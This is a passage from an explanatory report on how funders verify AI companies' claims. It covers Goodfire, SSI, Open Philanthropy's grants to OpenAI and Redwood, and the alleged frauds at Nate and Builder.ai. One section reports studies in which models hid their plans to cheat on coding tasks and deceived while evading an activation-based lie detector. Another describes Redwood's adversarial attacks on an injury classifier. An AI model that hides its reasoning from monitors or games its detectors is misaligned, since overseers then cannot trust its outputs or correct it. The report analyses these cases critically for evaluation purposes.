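Investing in a company because of its people also gets harder to defend as time passes. In September 2024, SSI was three months old and had little to show. By July 2026 it had two years of experiments, which an investor with enough bargaining power could ask to see. Nvidia got some access. It isn't publicly known whether earlier investors asked for any.

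### Goodfire's funding and its main customer

Goodfire has raised smaller rounds than Safe Superintelligence, and has done so on the basis of published research. It raised $7 million in 2024, with early backing from the safety funds Juniper and Lionheart. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. B Capital led its $150 million Series B in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

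Later that year OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be easier to understand than most researchers think. Other researchers responded with praise and scepticism.

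Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed it among four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

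For an investor, this is a strong customer reference, because OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers and can try Goodfire's tools on models that no venture fund could obtain. But OpenAI's interest doesn't show that the tools work. A buyer in the middle of a security crisis might pay for a method with only a modest chance of working, and OpenAI has not published a comparison between Goodfire's tools and simpler ones.

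### Two of Goodfire's technical claims

Goodfire claims that reading a model's internals can reduce hallucinations. The method, which Goodfire calls reinforcement learning from feature rewards, relies on probes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, *x*, and estimates a probability:

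p = σ(w · x + b)

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *x*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on statements labelled true or false. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain some information about whether the model is making things up.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire's researchers built a training process around such probes:

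1. A probe scans the model's answer and flags claims that look hallucinated.
2. The model gets a chance to withdraw or correct each flagged claim.
3. Other probes grade the attempt, and the grade becomes the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that it earns higher rewards.

The researchers applied this to Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google that anyone can download. They reported that the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original and performed about as well on standard benchmarks. The 58% reflects both the training and the probes, which were still monitoring the model and prompting corrections, so a customer who used the trained model alone should expect a smaller improvement.

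Another of Goodfire's claims concerns sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into parts that people can understand. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises having many active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "street address".

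Goodfire used these features to build a detector for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to catch personal information in messages to its AI agents. Privacy rules prevented training on real messages, so the detector had to learn from synthetic examples and then work on real ones. Goodfire reported that the detector was much more accurate than asking a language model of the same size whether a message contained personal information. That baseline is fairly weak, because small models are often poor judges.

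### What other researchers dispute

A more demanding baseline for a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe on the raw activations, which takes less compute because it needs no autoencoder. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared the two at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The plain probes did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found something similar across 113 datasets. The autoencoders sometimes beat the other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

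Goodfire's claim about Rakuten concerned a different task, so these results do not refute it. Sparse autoencoders may also be more useful for discovering unexpected concepts than for detecting known ones. But the results mean that an investor should compare a sparse autoencoder's score with the plain probe's before accepting it.

The hallucination work raises a different worry, that a model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to fool it rather than become more honest. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) reports this happening with written reasoning. After a model was penalised for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a detector that reads activations, as Goodfire's probes do. Under some training conditions,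 the model deceived more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. It became honest when the detector was more accurate or when there were tighter limits on how far training could change the model.

As a safeguard, Goodfire's reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot earn a higher reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true. An outsider can test for this by having people check the trained model's answers against reliable sources.

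### What two weeks of testing could settle

One technical reviewer working full time for two weeks would spend about 80 hours, roughly as long as the technology investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues spent on all their diligence for a deal. The cost would be trivial for a $150 million round.

The reviewer could rerun Goodfire's hallucination experiment on the original model and the trained model, each with and without the probes running. This would separate the effect of training from the effect of monitoring. If the trained model without probes barely beat the original, Goodfire would have a useful monitor but a weak claim about training. The reviewer could also train another version using an ordinary language model to set the rewards, to see whether reading the internals has any benefit besides lower cost.

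A reviewer should measure both the hallucination rate and the number of correct claims per answer, because training can lower both. Suppose the original model makes 20 claims per answer, four of them false, and the trained model makes ten, one of them false. The hallucination rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the number of correct claims has also fallen, from 16 to nine. Checking about 500 claims from each version would be enough to distinguish a 20% rate from a 10% one with confidence, provided the claims came from many different answers.

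To see whether the method works beyond the model Goodfire chose, the reviewer could repeat a smaller version on another downloadable model, without telling Goodfire in advance which one. Fitting new probes and comparing them with sparse autoencoder features could take a few days. Repeating the full reinforcement learning might take longer than two weeks if the code needed much adjustment, and a failure could then reflect the reviewer's inexperience with the method rather than a flaw in it.

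At SSI, the reviewer would first need the kind of access Nvidia obtained. The most useful experiment would compare SSI's method with an ordinary model trained with the same data and amount of computing power, at three or four sizes, using test questions that SSI's researchers had never seen. This could show whether SSI's method has an advantage and whether that advantage grows with size, as Sutskever implied when he called the research "worthy of scaling up".

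If SSI's model learns while in use, the reviewer could run the same 1,000 harmful requests before and after the model reads a large batch of new documents. This test would clearly show a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 3%, but not a rise from 1% to 1.2%, which could still matter a great deal in a product with millions of users.

In two weeks, a reviewer could find out whether SSI has a definition of alignment, a way to measure it in its current models, and results that beat a simple alternative, but could not establish that a future superintelligence will be safe. If SSI had none of the three after two years, its safety claim would still rest on its founders' reputations.

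At both companies, the reviewer should interview researchers separately about failed experiments and ask to see the logs, because a published paper may leave the failures out. The answers also show how a company treats bad news. Even careful researchers can overstate an early finding, as the safety nonprofit Redwood Research acknowledged when it corrected one of its results.

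## How grantmakers checked OpenAI and Redwood Research

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) is a large American funder of AI safety research. It gave money to OpenAI in 2017, mainly to get close to OpenAI's leaders. From 2021 it supported Redwood Research, a new nonprofit whose first large project achieved less than Redwood initially suggested. Much of what outsiders know about the OpenAI grant comes from Open Philanthropy, while much of what they know about the Redwood funding comes from Redwood itself.

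### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI was a nonprofit a little over a year old when it received the grant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, for any purpose OpenAI chose, with no shares in return. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

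Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It argued that the leading labs would decide how seriously AI researchers took safety, and that only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly among them. It thought that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be one of the most important organisations in the world, and a funder already working with it could respond to events nobody could predict in 2017. Like a venture fund, Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large result.

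This argument did not depend on any tested safety claim. The main evidence that OpenAI meant its stated mission of building safe AI was that its leaders appeared to share Open Philanthropy's values. At first, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought it might sometimes be safer to keep a breakthrough secret. OpenAI's later statements were closer to that view, and by the time of the grant Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement.

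Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leadership, and consulted other AI labs, safety organisations and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, so readers could give its judgement less weight. But it did not publish an assessment by anyone without such ties, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication.

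Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mostly gained "mutual validation", because a funder known for worrying about AI risk was now publicly supporting it. If he was right, other donors and job applicants may have treated the grant as a sign that someone had checked OpenAI's approach to safety, much as smaller investors rely on a lead investor.

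### What the board seat could reveal

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. Directors can usually also see budgets, question managers and inspect internal records. A typical minority investor gets far less access. A director could find out whether a safety team existed, how much money it had and how managers argued about releasing a model. A director could also have checked whether OpenAI kept its later pledge of computing power for safety research.

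A board seat is less useful for checking technical claims. Directors mostly hear summaries from managers, and a director who doubts a result needs someone to rerun the experiment. There is no public sign that Karnofsky arranged independent tests of OpenAI's systems, although in 2017 they were far less capable than today's and there was less to test.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. These questions would help assess the funder's influence, but a lab could do well on all of them while making inaccurate statements about safety. None of the reviews appears to be public. People close to the funder have said that its seat on OpenAI's board kept safety and governance on the leadership's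 agenda and led to some good changes, but that they can't give details because of confidentiality.

Karnofsky's board seat may have given him valuable information. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a press report that the researchers who later founded Anthropic first went to OpenAI's board to try to have Sam Altman, the chief executive, removed, and left when this failed. Karnofsky was probably still a director at the time, so he would have heard serious complaints from people who knew the company well. But he would have been poorly placed to judge them, because Dario Amodei, who led the group that left, was by then his brother-in-law. How Karnofsky responded is not public.

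Karnofsky resigned from the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Loeber, in *A timeline of the OpenAI board*, places the resignation in the autumn but could not find the exact date. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September, but the funder does not seem to have kept a formal right to a seat. The family tie, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed at the start, thus helped to end its access. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and helps to write its safety policy.

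Toner's experience shows how little a director may learn if managers won't share information. She and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In an interview the next year, she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). She said that he had withheld information for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's reconstituted board said instead that a law firm's review had traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. If Toner is right, even directors with the legal power to fire the chief executive could not count on being told about a major product launch.

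Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board probably helped Open Philanthropy understand the company's leaders better, and it gave him a chance to influence them. There is no public evidence that he used it to verify a safety claim. If he did, his duties as a director would have prevented him from sharing most of what he found with other funders.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021, Redwood's first year. The published explanation, a few lines long, describes Redwood as a new institution that researches AI alignment to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. It gives no reason for choosing Redwood or for the size of the grants.

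Open Philanthropy was at least as close to Redwood as it had been to OpenAI. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* lists a board of three: Karnofsky, Christiano and Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas. Open Philanthropy's staff often worked from Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran. Christiano had proposed Redwood's first large project.

The project aimed to train an AI system so thoroughly that, as far as anyone could tell, it would never fail in a chosen way. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed the next one. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described or implied an injury to a person or animal. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100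 times.

Redwood used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic actions by a future AI, where even one failure might be too many. It chose them because ordinary people could recognise a failure and a small model could do the task reasonably well.

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. Redwood did this in several rounds:

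1. Contractors labelled 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of which contained injuries, and Redwood trained a baseline classifier on them.
2. Contractors wrote 1,492 new excerpts to fool the classifier. They could submit one only if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier put the probability below 5%.
3. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these attacks, which produced another 12,514 excerpts.
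4. Contractors produced 4,904 more excerpts with a special editing tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements, ranked by how far they would lower it.
5. Other contractors labelled the new excerpts, since many turned out not to contain an injury, and Redwood retrained the classifier on them.

Redwood's final system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. The filter rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but human judges thought the surviving text was about as good as unfiltered text.

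To estimate how often injuries would still get through, let *c* be 1 if an accepted sentence contains an injury and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the share of possible continuations of that prompt that the filter accepts. The estimated failure rate is

F = Σ(c/p) ÷ Σ(1/p)

where both sums cover all the test sentences that the filter accepted. Dividing by *p* gives more weight to prompts for which the filter rejects most attempts. With those prompts the system keeps drawing until something passes, so a simple count of failures could make it look safer than it is.

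| Measure | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in unfiltered text | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Estimated injuries after filtering | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in the test set | 2 | 2 |
| Time to find a successful attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a successful attack without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The drop from 2.4% to 0.003% came from filtering with the baseline classifier at a strict threshold. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text, because both estimates rested on two missed injuries and the uncertainty range around each extended to zero. The training did roughly double the time contractors needed to find a successful attack.

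The figures also show how much the choice of test matters when checking such a claim. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the baseline system by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled examples and cost $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A funder that labelled 100,000 random outputs and found no failures could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.003%.

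### The correction

Redwood announced the results in May 2022 as progress towards techniques that could substantially reduce the risk of AI systems that deceive their developers. Some readers credited adversarial training with the thousandfold drop in failures, although the paper attributed it to the baseline filter. One reader noticed that attacks had become only twice as hard and asked whether the project had worked. A member of the team replied that the announcement should have said more about this and that they had hoped for a bigger improvement.

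Ziegler and colleagues also scaled back their early claim that the editing tool made attacks ten times faster. That figure, reported in the first version of the paper, came from an informal trial with one contractor, who had found only one successful attack in three and a half hours without the tool. The final version reported a larger comparison in which the tool made attacks less than twice as fast. It also dropped the 0.003% figure from the abstract.

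Redwood published its correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, on 17 September 2022. Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote that "the tone of our original blog post was too positive" and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished. The project had fallen "well short" of its goal of a system with no detectable failures.

The correction drew on new evidence. After the paper came out, Thomas used the editing tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. Finding this failure took about 40 minutes. Redwood also found that its classifier had barely learned from the tool-assisted attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of these attacks as safe,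 although most contained injuries.

dmz suggested several explanations. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had been hurt the day before, so the classifier never trained on the worst failures. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The measured improvement might also have come largely from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, in which case it would not carry over to a new kind of attack. Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general, since better choices might have produced a better result.

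It is unclear how much Open Philanthropy contributed to the correction. Karnofsky read a draft of the paper and gave detailed feedback on the correction, as did several people outside Open Philanthropy. He may have pushed for a franker account, but he was also on Redwood's board, and none of the public documents mentions a grant review. Redwood said it made the correction because of its limited success and its follow-up results.

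Open Philanthropy awarded Redwood another $10.7 million over 18 months. Its page for a later grant dates this award to August 2022, three months after the announcement and a month before the correction. Open Philanthropy's staff may already have known about the weak results and decided that Redwood's people were worth funding anyway. Its public explanation of the award is three sentences long and does not mention the project.

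A technical check would have been cheap. Redwood had put its attack tool online, so a grantmaker could have hired someone to spend a day looking for blatant failures. At the rates Redwood reported, labelling even a random sample of 100,000 outputs would have cost around $33,000, or about 0.3% of the new grant.

A check before the project began might have been less conclusive. Critics later argued that the failure was predictable, because researchers had spent years trying, with little success, to make models resist much weaker attacks. Thomas replied that Redwood had read this literature and consulted experts before starting. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who has advised Redwood, thought the problem was a good choice and blamed the execution. He also pointed out that almost any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight. A grantmaker who funds only what most experts expect to work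 will miss some important discoveries, so checking often during a risky project makes more sense than demanding near-certainty at the start.

Thomas later wrote that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both on Open Philanthropy's staff, had warned him several times about growing too fast, and that he had been wrong not to listen. Their warnings are evidence that the funder was paying attention to how Redwood was run, but they give little indication of whether anyone at the funder had independently tested the classifier.

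### How funders review technical grants now

Coefficient Giving still relies heavily on its own staff. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, applicants first submitted an expression of interest of up to 300 words, and staff invited promising applicants to submit full proposals. A staff member typically investigates each proposal, consults outside experts where necessary and writes an internal case for or against it. Staff often add numerical forecasts, such as the probability that a project will reach a certain result by a certain date. In 2022 the organisation published an analysis of how accurate these had been. The forecasts make it harder to redefine success afterwards, though outsiders rarely see them for individual grants.

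Expert time can be scarcer than money. By early 2023, Cotra had taken over much of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking. Cotra said that emergency applications from groups that lost funding when FTX collapsed had delayed contact with researchers Steinhardt recommended. A grantmaker with that workload can read a paper and call a few references, but will struggle to repeat an experiment.

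The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project works more like a conventional research council. It funds defined projects, and an advisory board of outside experts supports the institute's own researchers. A funder of a defined project can set milestones, ask for progress reports and compare the results with the proposal. The grants to OpenAI and Redwood were general support, which leaves the recipient free to change its plans and usually to decide what to publish. That freedom is valuable in a young field, and Redwood used it to move on to simpler experiments, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a grant has failed.

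The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. One of its managers usually investigates an application, and the others then vote on it. Several managers have worked elsewhere in AI safety, so they can often judge a proposal quickly, but they are also more likely to know the applicant. The fund has published short explanations of many of its grants. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed the outcomes of its 2018 and 2019 grants. Such retrospectives remain unusual, and for small grants a thorough one could cost a large fraction of the award.

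All three funders rely mainly on expert judgement of people and plans, and none is publicly known to routinely repeat grantees' experiments. Publication partly makes up for this, because other researchers can then find mistakes without being paid by the funder, as one of Redwood's readers did. But funders cannot count on such checks when a grantee publishes only its successes.

### How a grantmaker's incentives differ

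A venture fund can profit from a startup's false claims if it sells its shares while other investors still believe them. A grantmaker has no shares to sell, and if its goal is to make AI safer, it benefits from learning that a method does not work because it can redirect the money. It also faces less competition, because few nonprofits can find another funder who will support them without checking their claims.

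Grantmakers therefore have more freedom to check than most venture funds, but less pressure to do so. A weak startup eventually runs out of customers or fails to raise its next round, and its investors lose money, whereas a weak research organisation can survive for as long as its main funder believes in it. The funder's staff may be slow to admit a mistake, particularly if they recommended the grant and work alongside the people who received it.

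Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, partly because the organisation might then become "accountable primarily to us". It would then have to either give guidance that no one else balanced or leave the organisation with almost no accountability. This concern hardly applied to OpenAI, which had other large donors, but it did apply to Redwood, which had received about $21 million by early 2023, about $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy.

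Independent review is harder still because there are few experts. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, and later proposed Redwood's project and joined its board. Karnofsky represented Open Philanthropy on the boards of both OpenAI and Redwood. Both men were well qualified, and excluding everyone connected to an applicant might have left Open Philanthropy with reviewers who understood the work poorly. A funder could instead let connected experts explain the research and leave the decision to people with no ties to the applicant. It could also hire specialists from outside AI safety for narrow questions, such as whether a classifier resists attack, since many academics and security researchers have the right skills.

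Grantees will also be more willing to report failures if they expect a funder to treat an honest correction as a reason to trust them. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million after its correction. Oliver Habryka, who had commented on the draft, later praised Redwood for admitting the overstatement and said he knew of no similar error by it since. A startup that published a similar correction just after a funding round could lose customers and give its investors grounds for a lawsuit.

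## Nate and Builder.ai: automation claims that passed several funding rounds

AI washing means overstating what a company's AI does in order to win investors or customers. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) applies the term both to services that rely on people but are sold as fully autonomous and to ethics pledges with no policy or audits behind them. Prosecutors accuse the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of selling human labour as AI. Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building an app "as easy as ordering pizza", became famous for the same accusation, although its best-documented problem was its revenue.

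### What Nate's investors asked and saw

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A shopper buying trainers from any online shop could tap once in the app, and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and payment details and place the order. Nate charged $1 for this, according to The Information.

At least one investor tested the claim before the seed round, Nate's first large fundraising. According to the SEC's civil complaint (2025), Saniger arranged for an employee of a venture fund, "Investor A", to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The employee also asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied in February 2020 that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and their main shopping sites. The SEC alleges that workers were placing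 virtually every order by hand at the time, and that Nate had no working AI model.

The fund had asked the right question, but it should have followed up on Saniger's answer. His figures left out problems such as declined cards, and the lower range was based on the assumption that the user base represented the whole world. He gave no order counts or dates. The fund could have asked how many of the previous month's orders the software had completed alone, and requested the records.

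| Round | Money raised | What Saniger told investors | What the SEC alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, closed April 2020 | At least $8 million, half of it from Investor A | AI completed purchases, in ten seconds on average; 93% to over 99% success | Contractors, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders |
| Series A, closed June 2021 | About $34 million | Neural networks used shopping sites as a consumer would | A Nate employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero" that month |

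Press reports give higher totals. TechBriefly's *AI shopping app founder charged with investor fraud* (2025) puts the Series A at $38 million and Nate's total funding at over $50 million. Saniger's sale of $3 million of his own shares to a Series A investor may explain part of the difference.

Investor A put another $5.4 million into the Series A after more than a year as a shareholder, so it had apparently not discovered the problem. Other funds may have been reassured by this second investment and treated it as a proxy for due diligence, but the complaint does not give their reasons.

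### How the claim survived

Saniger allegedly planned for the checks investors were likely to make. According to the SEC, he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so test purchases would succeed. He also gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports that when a storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a call centre in Romania to handle the backlog, and Saniger had investors' orders put first.

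Few employees knew the app's real automation rate. Saniger told the automation engineers not to discuss the AI's progress with other staff, the SEC alleges. He also restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the rate, sometimes calling the data a "trade secret", according to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which summarises the criminal indictment. A fund that called a Nate designer or salesperson for a reference could have heard honest praise from someone who believed the app was automated.

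In autumn 2021, after the Series A had closed, Nate began completing a significant share of orders with bots, simple programs that each work only on particular websites. Saniger had said in his seed pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or permanently changes its design. An investor who saw only the new automation rate might have concluded that the technology worked, although these bots could not deliver the promised service at every online shop.

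The Information reported in June 2022, citing sources, that workers had entered the details by hand for a significant portion of Nate's orders in 2021, sometimes hours after the customer tapped the button. Nate then failed to raise its next round, shut down in January 2023 and returned nothing to its shareholders.

### The prosecution

Federal prosecutors and the SEC brought parallel cases against Saniger on April 9, 2025. The indictment contains one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC wants him to give up his gains, pay penalties and stay out of the management of public companies. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his plea that December. He is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. There appears to be no public report of a trial or verdict since then, so the conduct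 described above is still only alleged.

Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) calls these the two agencies' first AI-washing cases under the new Trump administration. The law firm takes them as a sign that founders of private companies remain exposed to enforcement. But it warns that they may be a poor guide to less clear-cut cases, because most of the investigation happened under the previous administration and the alleged fraud was brazen.

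A startup that repeats an untested error rate in good faith has done something much less serious than what Saniger is accused of. It could still face legal trouble, because Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, one of the laws the SEC invoked, covers some negligent misstatements as well as deliberate ones. In Nate's case, though, the charges came almost three years after the press report, by which time the investors' money was gone.

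### What happened at Builder.ai

Builder.ai's investors included Microsoft and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Kuwait. The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai* puts the total invested at about $450 million, while TechInformed reports more than $500 million. The last funding round to set a valuation put the company at about $1.5 billion.

In October 2024, Builder.ai borrowed $50 million from lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. The lenders had seen a sales forecast of $220 million for that year, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources. The company later told the lenders the real figure was about $50 million.

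Builder.ai's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, stepped down as chief executive in February 2025 and lost his majority of board seats. His successor, Manpreet Ratia, came from Jungle Ventures, one of the investors, and ordered an audit of the 2023 and 2024 accounts, according to a trade-press article on Cibeles's website. Existing investors put in another $75 million in March. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to around $45 million and its 2024 figure from $220 million to about $55 million. The Deep Dive mentions an earlier correction of the 2023 figure to $140 million, which was less than a third of the eventual reduction.

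In May 2025, Viola seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, leaving $5 million, Ratia said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The company began insolvency proceedings. Bloomberg's sources said the revenue gap was one reason for the seizure. Press reports also accused Builder.ai of inflating its revenue through sham deals with VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media company. VerSe co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegations "baseless and false".

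Many outlets reported that 700 engineers in India had posed as Builder.ai's AI assistant, Natasha, and this story soon drew more attention than the one about revenue. Orosz (2025) repeated it in *The Pulse #137*, a newsletter for software engineers, then retracted it after speaking to former Builder.ai engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* quotes several of the mistaken headlines, one of which also mentions a "probe" into the company. The engineers' account does not establish how much of the work Builder.ai's AI did, and former staff may want to defend their own work. But a fund should not treat the case as proof that investors mistook hundreds of people for a machine.

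The story has nevertheless entered investors' own guidance. The checklist from UT Ventures, published the year after Orosz's retraction, still cites "Builder.ai's 700 engineers".

### Cheap tests

An unscripted demonstration might not have exposed Nate, although it is the usual advice for catching hidden human labour. Investor A's employee made a real purchase, but a hidden worker could have completed it whatever the employee chose to buy. The investor also needed to control who placed the order and measure how long it took.

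By the Series A, anyone could download the app. An investor could have asked 20 friends to place orders from their own accounts at different hours, and to compare the time of each tap with the time on the shop's confirmation email. This would have cost $20 in fees, plus the price of the goods. Saniger had claimed an average of ten seconds, so delays of minutes or hours would have shown that something was wrong, though not that people were doing the work, since software and shops can also be slow. Seed investors would have found this test harder to run, because Nate had not yet released the app to the public and knew who its test users were.

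Server logs would have provided more direct evidence. An investor could have picked orders at random from Nate's payment records and asked an engineer to show in the logs which program had completed each step of the purchase. A handful of orders would have been enough, because if software handled 93% of orders alone, the chance that five random orders would all be manual is 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. A dishonest company can edit its logs, so the investor should also compare them with outside records, such as shops' confirmations and cloud suppliers' bills. If Nate had refused to show its logs by calling them a trade secret, an investor could have offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and declined to invest if Nate still refused.

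Investors can also check payroll, because human labour has to be paid for. Saniger pitched a product that could handle 10,000 orders a day. If 7% of those needed a person for an assumed five minutes each, eight workers on eight-hour shifts could handle them. Without automation, the full 10,000 would take just over 100 workers. Prosecutors say Nate used hundreds of contractors, and The Information reports that its order volumes never took off. Contractors might not appear on a list of employees, so an investor would need bank statements or the call centre's invoices. The Information counted nearly 150 employees at Nate in 2022, which on its own would not have looked suspicious for a company with its funding.

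The equivalent test for Builder.ai's revenue was to match invoices to customers' payments. Suppose customers never paid for three-quarters of the sales reported for 2023, in line with the later restatement. If an investor had picked five invoices at random, with each invoice's chance of being picked proportional to its size, the probability that all five had been paid would have been about one in a thousand. The investor would also have needed to call the customers and look for payments going back to them, because two companies can create real bank receipts by paying each other for nothing. To test how much of the app-building was automated, an investor could have compared engineers' paid hours with the number of finished apps over several years.

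These checks need little or no knowledge of machine learning. It isn't public whether any investor in either company asked for them, apart from the test purchase and question described in the SEC's complaint.

### Who was watching

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on why such claims can survive several rounds. It covers 614 cases of alleged fraud at venture-funded American startups, including some that courts dismissed. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control. Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% higher likelihood of fraud, which fits the idea that investors in a crowded round leave the checking to one another. Startups that raised their first round in a hot market were also more likely to commit fraud later.

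Control of the board and similar features predicted fraud far better than the founder's age, education or experience. This is a problem for funds that mainly judge the team. The association may not be causal, because founders who intend to deceive may seek out lenient investors. Builder.ai fits the pattern, since the audit began only after the founder had lost control of the board.

After fraud was detected, accused founders started as many new venture-funded companies as similar founders who had never been accused. A fund therefore can't assume that a founder with a record of false claims will already have been unable to raise money.

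### Why the same tests are weaker for safety claims

Nate's automation allegedly failed on almost every order, so an investor could have found the problem in minutes. A demonstration can miss a rare safety failure, even when the developer is honest and unaware of it.

Logs are also harder to interpret for safety claims than for automation claims. A complete log can show whether a person or a program placed an order, but reviewers have to read a chatbot's answers to judge which ones are harmful, and two competent reviewers may disagree. If the harm happens later and elsewhere, as when a user acts on bad advice, the company's logs may not record it at all.

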